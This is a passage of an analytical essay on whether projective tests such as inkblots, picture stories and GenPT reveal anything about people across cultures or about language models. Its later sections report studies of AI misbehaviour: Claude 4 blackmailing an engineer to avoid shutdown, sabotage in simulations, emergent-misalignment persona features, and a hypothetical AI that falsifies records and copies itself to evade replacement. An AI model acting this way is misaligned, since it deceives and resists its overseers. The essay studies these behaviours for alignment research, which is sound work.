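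Meyer thinks the most likely cause is something the hospital records left out, such as how patients were referred. Even after matching, 55% of the Black patients had a psychotic diagnosis, compared with 28% of the white patients. Clinicians may also have diagnosed psychosis more readily in Black patients, in which case the diagnoses were biased and the tests may have been more accurate. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it treats the diagnoses as correct.

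Meyer concluded that the data "clearly support" using the system across ethnic groups, which is too strong a claim for a single study of this size. Only 88 white and 95 Black patients in the matched groups had usable diagnoses. With those numbers, a score could have correlated .35 with diagnosis in one group and .10 in the other without the difference reaching significance. The hospital sample also included only 14 Hispanic and 2 Native American patients, too few to test the concerns about Mexican students or Alaska Native prisoners.

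### International norms and culture-specific pictures

*Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer, 2007) combined 21 samples of adults from 17 countries and found them generally quite similar. This suggests that the gap between Mexican students' scores and Exner's norms came more from the norms than from the students being Mexican. *The Effects of Using the International versus Comprehensive System* describes the later debate among psychologists over which set of norms to use. However, similar averages don't show that a score predicts equally well in every country.

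The pictures in storytelling tests may be unfamiliar to some children. Costantino, Malgady and Rogler published *TEMAS (Tell-Me-A-Story)* between 1986 and 1988 as a culturally relevant alternative for children, and researchers have since studied it with Hispanic, Black and white children. Familiar scenes may well encourage a child to say more, but longer stories can raise scores without making them more valid. To find out whether such pictures work better, researchers would need to give the same children both sets and compare how well the scores predict something outside the test, such as behavior at school.

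### How language and cultural setting change a model's answers

Asking a model for a story from a particular country mostly changes the setting. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and one Ghanaian story had village elders and traditional dances. But most followed the same plot, in which a character in a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. An examiner who read only the Ghanaian stories might conclude that the model has a strong need for affiliation, without realizing that it writes this plot for nearly every country. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that the plot comes from largely American training text, but they couldn't check because OpenAI has described that text only vaguely.

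Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, found much the same in children's stories that five models wrote for 193 nationalities. They removed the words most typical of each nationality until a classifier could no longer identify which nationality a story was for. They had to remove only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, and the remaining text shared many phrases across nationalities. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may vary their plots more.

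Changing the language may affect features that a TAT scorer would count. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models write about 13,000 stories based on proverbs, some translated into other languages. The moral usually stayed the same after translation, but which characters acted or held power sometimes changed. The clearest examples don't show how common this was, because the researchers selected them for having the same moral and different roles. They also measured power by how close a character's name or description was in meaning to words such as "leader" and "victim", which is much cruder than reading the plot.

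When a model judges a moral dilemma, the language it reasons in seems to affect its verdict more than the language of the question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models stories about personal conflicts in English or Chinese and told them which of the two languages to reason in. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. Across nine models, switching the reasoning language changed the share of condemning verdicts by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for switching the story's language.

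Part of this effect may come from the instructions, which told models to act as a native speaker of the language. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts.

A model also doesn't necessarily adopt local values along with the local language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models' moral judgments with those of native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored .75 in English, .47 in Arabic and .32 in Hindi. The researchers also examined one model's reasoning. It mostly weighed consequences in every language except Hindi, where it put more emphasis on duty.

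### A changed disposition or a changed convention?

Li and colleagues argue that models keep the same moral priorities in both languages and merely become more lenient in Chinese. They estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm and loyalty, and found nearly the same ranking in every condition, with an average correlation of .88. That pattern would resemble an intercept difference, which a tester could correct with a separate cutoff for each language.

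Leniency can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate of condemnation moved by less than 3 points with either switch, but up to 19% of its individual verdicts changed. A more lenient standard would change verdicts in only one direction, so most of these changes must have had other causes. Weaker language skills could be one cause, and may also explain some of the poor agreement in Hindi.

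A model whose answers change with language may still have a stable disposition. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) notes that people who speak several languages usually get consistent results when they take the same questionnaire in each language. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which bilingual people made different moral judgments in a foreign language, and few psychologists would conclude that those people lacked moral dispositions. Dispositions are specific to kinds of situation, and the language of a conversation may be part of the situation.

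A tester needs to observe a model's behavior in both languages to tell whether its disposition changes with the language or only its storytelling conventions do. Suppose a model's stories contain twice as many betrayals in Russian as in English. If the model also deceives supervisors twice as often in simulated office work in Russian, its disposition probably depends on language. If it deceives them equally often in both languages, the extra betrayals are more likely a convention of Russian fiction, and a cutoff based on English stories would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

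### What could serve as norms for a model?

Norms for human stories describe people with childhoods, jobs and families. A scorer can apply the manual to a model's story, but comparing its score with human scores may be misleading. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), models' stories tend to be more uniformly positive and less emotionally intense than people's. Almost any model might therefore look unusually gentle when compared with human norms.

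Human norms can fail badly when applied to a model's questionnaire answers. Jelena Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used a personality questionnaire with items worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, and across 20,993 people the average answers to the two kinds correlated at between -.69 and -.82, depending on the trait. Across 56 models, they correlated at between +.61 and +.81. Some models tended to give high numbers and others low ones, almost regardless of the question. This tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people, so a model's percentile among humans would mostly reflect which numbers it tends to give.

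A panel of models given identical prompts would be a more sensible reference group. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension explained 47% of the variation in scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro on this dimension was almost two-thirds of the panel's whole range, so norms for one model may not suit even a closely related one.

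Choosing the panel is difficult because nobody has defined the population it should represent. A tester could count every released model once, or weight models by how many people use them. If one company releases six similar versions, counting each one would pull the norms toward that company's style. A panel of 50 is also too small to show whether a score occurs in only one model in a hundred, because each model accounts for two percentile points.

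A shared panel doesn't guarantee that scores mean the same thing for every model either. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) checked this with models that imitated particular people. In one condition, 21 questionnaire items differed significantly between DeepSeek and Qwen in how strongly they reflected the underlying trait, while none did between Gemma and Qwen.

Even good norms show only what is usual. If most models in the panel would deceive a supervisor, an average score is no reassurance.

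Norms for models would also age quickly. Meyer's *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms* lists several reasons why human norms shift, including new scoring rules, different kinds of participants and changes in how examiners give the test. The rules for judging whether an object fits the blot changed substantially over the life of Exner's system. With models, comparable changes can happen within months. For *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models one version of their instructions in April 2026 and another in June. They couldn't be sure whether differences came from the wording or from updates to the models in between.

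Testers could limit this problem by keeping some open-weight models, whose files anyone can store unchanged, and retesting them alongside each new model. If the old models' scores change, the cause must be the prompts, software or scoring. Retesting 50 models is far easier than recruiting thousands of people again. But a company can withdraw a proprietary model. Testers can then rescore its saved answers but can't give it new prompts.

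## What happened when projective tests were given to language models?

Psychologists can score the answers language models give to inkblots and the stories they tell about pictures, but none of the main studies checked whether the scores predict what a model does outside the test. The most elaborate study, GenPT, compared its diagnoses with the characters its researchers had told a model to play. For depression and suicide risk, its diagnoses were little better than guessing. Other studies found that models can be identified by their storytelling habits, but did not link those habits to behavior outside the test.

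### Inkblots

An early experiment with an AI called Norman shows how such answers can mislead. Its makers trained it only on captions from an online forum about mutilation and carnage, and it described death in every picture, according to Discover's *'Psychopath AI' Offers A Cautionary Tale for Technologists*. These answers would worry an examiner if a person gave them, but Norman had no urge to kill anyone and had only learned to describe pictures that way.

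In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the ten standard Rorschach cards to GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, once each. They asked the standard question ("What might it be?"), followed up each answer in the usual way, and scored the answers themselves by Exner's rules. GPT-4o gave 15 answers, Grok 10 and Gemini 20. GPT-4o and Grok mostly interpreted the whole blot, while Gemini mostly interpreted parts of it. Seven of GPT-4o's answers involved human movement, compared with three of Grok's and one of Gemini's.

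The prompts may explain some of these differences. Grok and Gemini gave no scorable answers to the standard question, so the researchers told them to respond "as a human test-taker" and asked what each picture reminded them of. When Grok said a blot resembled art projects "we did in school", it was doing roughly what the prompt asked. GPT-4o mentioned childhood stories without any such instruction. But each model had only one session, so nobody can tell how much its answers would change in a second.

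Csigó and Cserey also describe how a clinician would interpret the same answers from a person. Invented memories would suggest confabulation, and constantly asking what the examiner saw would suggest dependence. GPT-4o and Grok often mentioned masks and costumes, which count toward a paranoia scale in the Hungarian Rorschach system. Each also described one aggressive scene and then offered a gentler reading, such as dancing. A clinician might call this a defense mechanism, but the researchers suspect that the companies' safety policies caused it.

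They then asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to summarize the records. It miscounted some of the answers and interpreted the questions to the examiner as playful curiosity. It also judged Gemini's emotions to be well controlled, although Gemini gave five pure color answers, which clinicians associate with impulsive emotion. The study had no outside fact or behavior to check either interpretation against, and both may be wrong. Csigó and Cserey warn against treating the answers as evidence of an "inner world".

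### Picture stories

Kundu and Goswami showed 30 of the 31 TAT cards to GPT-4o and Alibaba's QvQ 72B. They scored the stories on the SCORS-G, a clinical scale with eight dimensions, including moral standards, self-esteem and how characters handle aggression. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote a "psychological report" on each storyteller.

Most scores fell between 3 and 5, and higher scores are healthier. GPT-4o's lowest aggression score was a 1, for a card showing a boy, a rifle and what looks like a surgical operation. QvQ scored 4 for aggression on nearly every card, which the researchers interpret as managed or neutral aggression. The 4s could also mean that there was little to score. GenPT uses the same scale, and its scoring instructions are to give a 4 when a story contains no evidence either way.

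Kundu and Goswami also saw little sign of long-term planning in the stories, and connected this with the claim in another paper that language models cannot plan by themselves. Researchers can test planning directly by giving a model a task that requires it. The study did not compare the TAT scores with performance on any such task, or with any other behavior.

In the larger study, Dzega and colleagues scored stories from 15 models on the same 1-to-7 scale. As scorers, they chose four models that agreed closely with one another. These four also agreed fairly well with human experts on 90 stories from the scoring guide, with correlations of .60 to .68.

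The four scorers, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, were also among the 15 storytellers, and models from these companies ranked highest. GPT-5, one of the scorers, had the highest average, 6.7. The three Llama models had the lowest, between 5.1 and 5.5. LLM judges tend to favor their own text, which may account for some of this gap. It can't explain the whole ranking, because two of the other scorers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged only 5.8 and 5.6.

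Newer and larger models generally did better within each family. Dzega and colleagues call this pattern consistent, but in their own figures GPT-4o mini (5.9) scored higher than the newer and larger GPT-4.1 (5.8), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (6.2) scored higher than the newer Claude Sonnet 4 (6.0). Writing skill probably accounts for much of the general trend. The models scored highest for complex characters, plausible cause and effect, and a coherent sense of identity. In people, the first two correlate with intelligence.

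The paper's abstract says that models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression." That is harsh, since even the three lowest-scoring dimensions, which included aggression, averaged between 4.92 and 5.54 out of 7. A lower score is also hard to interpret, because a dangerous model and a timid one could both get it. Violent stories can score low, but so can stories that avoid conflict altogether, since a high score requires a story to acknowledge hostility. Dzega and colleagues think that models may avoid the subject because companies train them to be inoffensive, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from an inability to write about it.

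Scores also varied by picture. They were lowest for a silhouette against a bright window and a figure huddled on the floor near a gun, two cards on which people also score lower. For the silhouette, the score for emotional investment in relationships fell to 4.60, perhaps because the card shows only one person. As in the earlier TAT study, the researchers did not test whether any score predicted how a model behaved elsewhere.

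### Unfinished sentences

In a sentence completion test, people finish openings such as "A man's job...". *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) introduces a 20-item version that either a language model or a trained person can score. It is meant to measure the complexity of how a person makes sense of experience, and it leaves out an older 36-item test's questions about gender roles, sex and family.

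*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) adapted the format by turning questionnaire items into sentences with a blank, which the model fills with a word for how often or how strongly something applies. The study calls this an indirect measure, but a model that fills the blank with "often" is still describing itself, so the method is closer to self-report than to a projective test.

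### GenPT: diagnosing a character that a model is playing

GenPT, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, combines newly made inkblots, pictures and unfinished sentences. The researchers showed Gemini a TAT card to check whether models recognize the classic materials, and it gave a card number and common interpretations. But its reply also named GenPT, so it evidently had information about the project, which may have made a TAT card a likely guess.

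They used image generators to make the pictures and blots, and had psychologists and art students review them. This left 28 scenes, 13 inkblots and 97 sentence openings, such as "I feel that my father is always...". The test then has three stages:

1. A model plays a character described in a written profile. It tells stories about 8 scenes, says what it sees in 10 blots and completes 20 sentences.
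2. A second model, the interpreter, scores the answers. It rates the stories on the SCORS-G, counts 22 features of the inkblot answers and rates each sentence from 0 (very positive) to 6 (severely conflicted).
3. The interpreter model, now with different instructions, reads the scores and explanations and diagnoses the character.

GenPT has no sound way to measure accurate perception, which is one of the few things the human Rorschach measures well. One of its inkblot scoring formulas gives credit for "popular" answers, meaning those that are common in a normative sample, but no normative sample exists for newly made blots. The formula also gives credit for answers that fit the blot's shape, although the interpreter receives only the text of the answers and can't see the blot.

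### Did GenPT make the right diagnoses?

For the mental health tasks, the first model played 15 characters from a collection of simulated counseling clients. Each character had a label from 0 to 3 for depression and another for suicide risk. The model saw a description of the character's psychological situation but not the labels. GenPT had to recover the labels from the character's answers. Wang and colleagues tried three small interpreter models and compared them with standard questionnaires that the characters also filled in.

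| Correct out of 15 | Depression | Suicide risk |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 2 | 3 |
| GenPT with Qwen3-8B | 3 | 6 |
| GenPT with Phi-4-mini | 6 | 4 |
| GenPT with Intern-S1 | 6 | 1 |
| Average from guessing among four levels | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Wang and colleagues see a clear advantage for GenPT here, but its best result was only 6 correct out of 15 (.40). Someone guessing at random among the four levels would get 6 or more right about 15% of the time. Over all six GenPT results, the interpreters were right 26 times out of 90, while guessing would average 22.5. Even if the 90 diagnoses were independent, a guesser would do at least that well about 23% of the time.

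Guessing evenly is also an easy standard to beat. With 15 people and four levels, the most common level must include at least 4 people, so always naming that level would be right at least 4 times, and more if the levels were unevenly distributed.

The questionnaires did even worse, but this may be due more to the cutoffs than to the answers. Wang and colleagues counted only exact matches, so a questionnaire whose cutoffs were one level too high could rank all the characters in the right order and still get every one wrong. A correlation between scores and labels would have shown whether this happened.

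For personality, the characters were 15 anime figures, with trait labels from an online community database. Here the questionnaires did better, giving the right level on 37% of ratings of five broad traits, such as extraversion, compared with 24% to 33% for GenPT. On the Myers-Briggs type, a popular four-letter personality code, the questionnaires averaged 0.7 wrong letters and GenPT averaged 1.2 to 2.2. Flipping a coin for each letter would average 2 wrong.

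### Unbiased, or just noisy?

Wang and colleagues expected ambiguous materials to hide the purpose of the test and so discourage models from giving the answers that look best. To check for this bias, they repeated the tests with two added instructions. In one, they described a job interview and told the character to show its best self. In the other, they described a confidential counseling room and asked for honesty.

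On the suicide questionnaire, 71% of the answers that changed in the job interview moved in the healthier direction, as did 88% of those that changed in the counseling room. The second result is odd, because a promise of confidentiality should encourage people to admit distress. GenPT showed no consistent drift toward healthier answers on suicide risk.

However, GenPT's diagnoses of the same characters hardly agreed from one condition to another. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance), was between .67 and .79 for the two mental health questionnaires. The twelve corresponding figures for GenPT ranged from -.42 to .05, and ten were negative. Random diagnoses would also show no drift toward healthy answers, so the lack of drift does not by itself show that GenPT's diagnoses are accurate.

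The researchers attribute the low agreement to the small sample, since GenPT gives only one diagnosis per character. A small sample makes kappa imprecise, but the estimates should still scatter around the true value. If GenPT's true agreement were as high as the questionnaires', at least some of the twelve estimates should have been well above zero, even though they share data.

The paper's guide to the results classes low agreement without a consistent direction as noise. The paper also reports that GenPT never showed the questionnaire's pattern of bias, which it defines as a drift toward healthier results combined with high agreement. GenPT could not have met this definition, because its agreement on these tasks was never high. It did drift in one case, when 82% of the depression diagnoses that changed in the job interview became healthier with Intern-S1 as interpreter.

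A last experiment tested whether GenPT would detect a real change. Before the test, the character had a long conversation with a sympathetic psychologist, which should make it seem less depressed. With Qwen3-8B as interpreter, the average depression rating shifted by 0.80 levels, ten times the questionnaire's shift of 0.08. With the other two interpreters, it shifted by 0.07 and 0.00. All three were given the same answers, so the large shift depended on the choice of interpreter.

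Even perfect accuracy would have shown only that one model can play an assigned persona and another can recognize it. That could help a company that wants its companion chatbot to stay in character. But the study used the persona's label as its criterion and did not observe how the model behaved outside the test, either as that persona or as its default assistant.

### Storytelling habits that identify a model

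Other researchers have studied models' storytelling without a projective test. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked six 2025 models to plan a story by choosing 20 items from a list of 200 requirements for plot, characters, setting and style. Each model did this 160 times under each of three instructions, with the list in a new order every time.

The measure of consistency was the number of items that appeared in both plans of a pair, divided by the number that appeared in either. With ordinary instructions, this averaged .31 for GPT-5 and .08 for Qwen, which means that two 20-item plans typically shared about 9 items for GPT-5 and about 3 for Qwen. Random choices would share 2 on average, so Qwen had only weak preferences.

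The differences between models were usually larger than the effect of the instructions, and the researchers call these regularities "dispositions". But when they told GPT-5 to be an optimistic or a pessimistic writer, it chose quite different items in the two roles, though it was about equally consistent in both.

*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used the same list, found that models chose style items 1.78 times as often as plot items. It defines "behavior" as choosing from the list, not writing the story afterwards. Neither study tested whether a model's choices predicted the stories it then wrote or anything it did outside fiction.

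For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) examined finished stories. They took 10,272 human stories, worked out a writing prompt for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 write to the same prompts. The resulting collection had 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. A language model then scored each story on 304 features, such as how often it jumps in time. The scores were consistent across repeated runs and agreed well with those of human readers.

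A classifier that used only narrative features, not stylistic ones, correctly identified which of the six sources wrote each story in 68% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. Claude's plots escalated less than any other source's. GPT-5.4 used gossip or rumor to drive the plot in 64% of its stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. Gemini gave 88% of its stories bleak and oppressive settings.

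These habits involve more than word choice. When the researchers had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwritten prose, the classifier still distinguished them from human stories almost as well as before. The five models also shared many habits. Their narrators explained the theme in 77% of stories, compared with 52% for human writers. Even the two least similar models were closer to each other than any model was to the humans.

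### Why a recognizable style may predict nothing

A habit can identify a writer if it is stable and differs from other writers' habits, but to predict conduct it must also be related to that conduct. Handwriting, for example, identifies people well, but graphologists could hardly judge personality from it.

StoryScope's purpose was to tell who wrote a story, and it did not test any behavior outside fiction. An examiner might infer from GPT-5.4's tendency to write about gossip that it would reveal confidential information. Testing that inference would require giving confidential information to many models and checking whether those that write more about gossip also reveal more. The tendency could come from the novels in a model's training data or from what raters liked in its stories, while its handling of secrets could come from entirely different training.

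The five models in StoryScope would be too few to show whether any of the 304 features is related to keeping secrets. With five cases, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If each feature gave one number per model, a search through all 304 would turn up about 15 that passed that threshold by chance, even if none were related to keeping secrets.

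## Does a character in a model's story speak for the model?

A scheming AI in a model's story is weak evidence that the model itself would scheme. Models write such characters because the plot needs them, because something in the prompt suggests them, or because the training data is full of rogue AIs. But a model and its characters are not completely separate. Anthropic has found that Claude's preferences can affect text it writes in someone else's voice, and that training on stories about well-behaved AIs makes a model behave better in tests.

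Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a story about an AI that runs a warehouse. In the story, the AI, called Marlow, learns that the owners plan to replace it. It falsifies its performance records and hides a copy of itself on a supplier's server. A reader might conclude that the chatbot is also disposed to scheme, meaning that it would deceive the people in charge of it to pursue goals of its own. That conclusion needs four premises:

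1. The scheming came from the model, rather than from the request or the genre.
2. The model supplied it because of a tendency of its own, and not just because it knows how such stories go.
3. The tendency belongs to the persona that does the model's work, usually its default assistant, and not only to Marlow.
4. The tendency affects what the model does with tools and files as well as what it writes.

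### Other reasons to write a schemer

An AI that accepts its replacement doesn't make much of a story. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, point out that training data contains many familiar plots, including one in which an AI attacks humans to protect itself. Given a suitable prompt, a chatbot will play that part as readily as it plays the rejected lover in a love triangle.

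*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by three Anthropic researchers, gives an example of a model drawing on this stock. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. Claude completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about AI takeover. The researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal.

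Cues in the prompt can affect a story even when the model is told to ignore them. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. No story contained the word. But when a second copy of the model was shown two stories and asked which was written with a given secret word, it chose correctly 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, compared with 50% by chance. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

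These stories revealed a word in the prompt that the model had been instructed to hide, much as the projective hypothesis would predict, but the experiment did not test whether stories also reveal dispositions. If a tester's instructions mention deception or shutdown, the tester may later find those themes in the story and attribute them to the model rather than to the instructions.

The direction of the effect also varied. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid any theme associated with the word, most wrote stories so far from it that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. Opus, hiding the word "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at more than ninety. An examiner might take this for a sign of aggression. As with Walter Mitty and the inhibited aggressor, the same content can come from opposite causes, but here the researchers knew the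 cause because they had written the prompt.

A model may also write a convincing schemer because it is good at writing characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. An LLM judge deducted points for each inconsistency between the performance and the character's profile.

| Type of character | Average score |
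|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

GLM-4.6 played villains best, with a score of 2.96, but it also had the highest average across all four levels. Its villain score therefore looks more like a sign of general acting ability than of sympathy with villains.

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. They found that models did especially badly with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all of their results. The largest drop came between flawed heroes and egoists, and it was bigger for Grok 4 (0.56) and Qwen3-Max (0.65) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). Unless xAI and Alibaba did more safety training than Anthropic, something else must also contribute. But if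 safety training does make villains less convincing, a model's trained habits affect the characters it writes, and the inference from Marlow to the chatbot becomes more plausible.

### The case for the inference

The best argument for the inference is that models seem to use some of the same internal machinery to represent bad characters and to behave badly themselves. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied copies of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on bad advice in a single field. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features, to look for features that had become more active.

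One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. When the researchers amplified it in the normal GPT-4o, the model's answers became malicious, in the style of a comically evil character. Suppressing it in the malicious copies improved their answers. Several of the other features with the strongest effects also concerned fiction, including one for sarcasm by fictional characters. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, its reasoning included a reference to a "bad boy" persona.

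Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Amplifying a single feature raised a normal model's rate of misaligned behavior to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Marks and colleagues describe related 2025 work on "persona vectors", patterns of activity for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Prompts and training both change a model's behavior through these patterns.

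Shared machinery means a model's villains and its conduct could be connected, but it doesn't make a villain a warning sign. Even a harmless model probably needs its representation of villainy to write Marlow. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the feature distinguished good models from bad ones when the models were answering users as assistants, but they did not test whether it also does so when the models are writing fiction. They also judged misalignment mostly from answers to 44 chat prompts, so the feature's link to how models behave when using tools is less certain.

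More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Claude's preferences influenced what it wrote in a user's voice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, Claude would calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Asked to continue it, Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, some with heads and tails reversed, Claude generally favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before assistant training, the same model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability.

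This is close to what a projective tester hopes for. The model was writing as somebody else, yet its text reflected preferences that Anthropic had already measured in another way. But those preferences were extreme, and the coin determined what Claude would have to do next, whereas Marlow's crimes don't affect what the chatbot has to do. To support the inference from character to model, researchers would need to show the same influence for milder traits, in stories whose outcome makes no difference to the assistant.

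### The case against it

Writers who invent murderers are rarely murderers themselves, and a language model has even more practice at writing characters unlike itself. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that a language model is a simulator, which can produce any number of characters without being any of them. Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea and illustrated it with the game of 20 questions.

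In twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can play without choosing one, by giving answers that fit its earlier answers and then naming some object that fits them all when the player gives up. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object, which it couldn't do if it had settled on one at the start. Similarly, a model need not have settled on a fixed character when it begins a story. If it wrote the warehouse story again, Marlow might train its successor and wish it luck.

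Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no true voice behind the characters, and that "it is role-play all the way down." This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from one story, but a weaker one to drawing them from a thousand. A model that writes a treacherous Marlow in 700 of those stories has a stable tendency, even if it never settles on one version of the character. The tester would still have to show that the tendency extends beyond fiction.

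The paper is also mainly about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The coin-flip result suggests that this later training gives a model preferences that show up outside its assistant role, so a strict simulator view fits today's chatbots less well. The view also doesn't imply that chatbots are safe. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that when a model can send email, the difference between playing a character with goals and really having them starts to look "a little moot."

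Marks and colleagues take a position between these two. In their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and developers then select and refine one of them, the Assistant. They think people can reasonably predict an AI's behavior from the Assistant's traits, such as its honesty or ambitions. This doesn't extend to the traits of Marlow, a different character written by the same model. They are unsure how complete the account is and discuss several alternatives. In one, the model is an alien agent that only pretends to be the Assistant. In another, the model writes a whole story around the Assistant, who may be sincerely helpful at first and become corrupted later, as in *Breaking Bad*. If that were right, the plots a model tends to write might be more informative than the villains in them.

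One experiment supports keeping characters and the Assistant apart. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a simulation where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. A story about an AI called Marlow could therefore make Claude look worse than it is. But the AI also misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the separation was far from complete.

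### Keavney's experiment with the rogue-AI plot

If models have learned from science fiction that AIs turn on their makers, they may expect the same of AIs in real life. Mark Keavney, who posts on the forum LessWrong, designed an experiment to look for this and ran it on ChatGPT and Claude. The models read about a hypothetical language model that could plausibly misbehave, for instance because a newer model with different values was about to replace it. The experiment varied the wording of the scenario and the task:

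| | Write a science fiction story | Predict what would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | The rogue-AI plot has the most encouragement | Only the wording suggests fiction |
| Plain wording | Only the task suggests fiction | Nothing suggests fiction |

The measure was how often the hypothetical AI misbehaved, for example by sabotaging its replacement or copying itself elsewhere. More misbehavior in stories than in predictions would show only that a model can reproduce the plot. Comparing the two kinds of prediction is more informative, because if dramatic wording leads a model to predict more misbehavior even when it is asked to be realistic, the plot may be influencing its judgment outside fiction.

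Even that result would not show what the model itself would do. Keavney acknowledges that the outcome is a hypothetical prediction and that a measure of real misalignment would be much better. A model might also predict sabotage because its training data included published research in which AIs resisted replacement, and such a prediction would not show that the model is dangerous.

The wording is also hard to interpret, because the dramatic version combines several cues. Keavney replies that plain wording isn't necessarily more realistic, since real people have names and personal lives and use colorful language. Testers could find out which cues matter by adding them one at a time.

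### What happens when a model learns from stories

Anthropic tested more directly how fiction influences a model's conduct by changing the fiction. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a simulated office to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chat, had not prepared the models for such situations, and that the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories.

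To test this, the team had a language model write new stories in which an AI follows the principles Anthropic set out for Claude. The stories were clearly fictional and were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on the stories, then on general chat transcripts, and compared it with one trained only on the transcripts. Training on the stories significantly reduced misbehavior in the simulated tests. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

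The stories account for only part of that reduction, because the documents also contributed. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, but the researchers don't know whether those themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked. A separate experiment used a different method, training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, and reduced average misconduct from 22% to about 1%.

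Bad examples in training text can also influence a model. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had been trained on Anthropic's own research describing that AI. However, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that such text is unlikely to be a major cause of real misconduct. It discusses an experiment in which researchers made a model more likely to cheat by training it on documents about cheating. Even simple further training on the model's behavior removed most of the effect.

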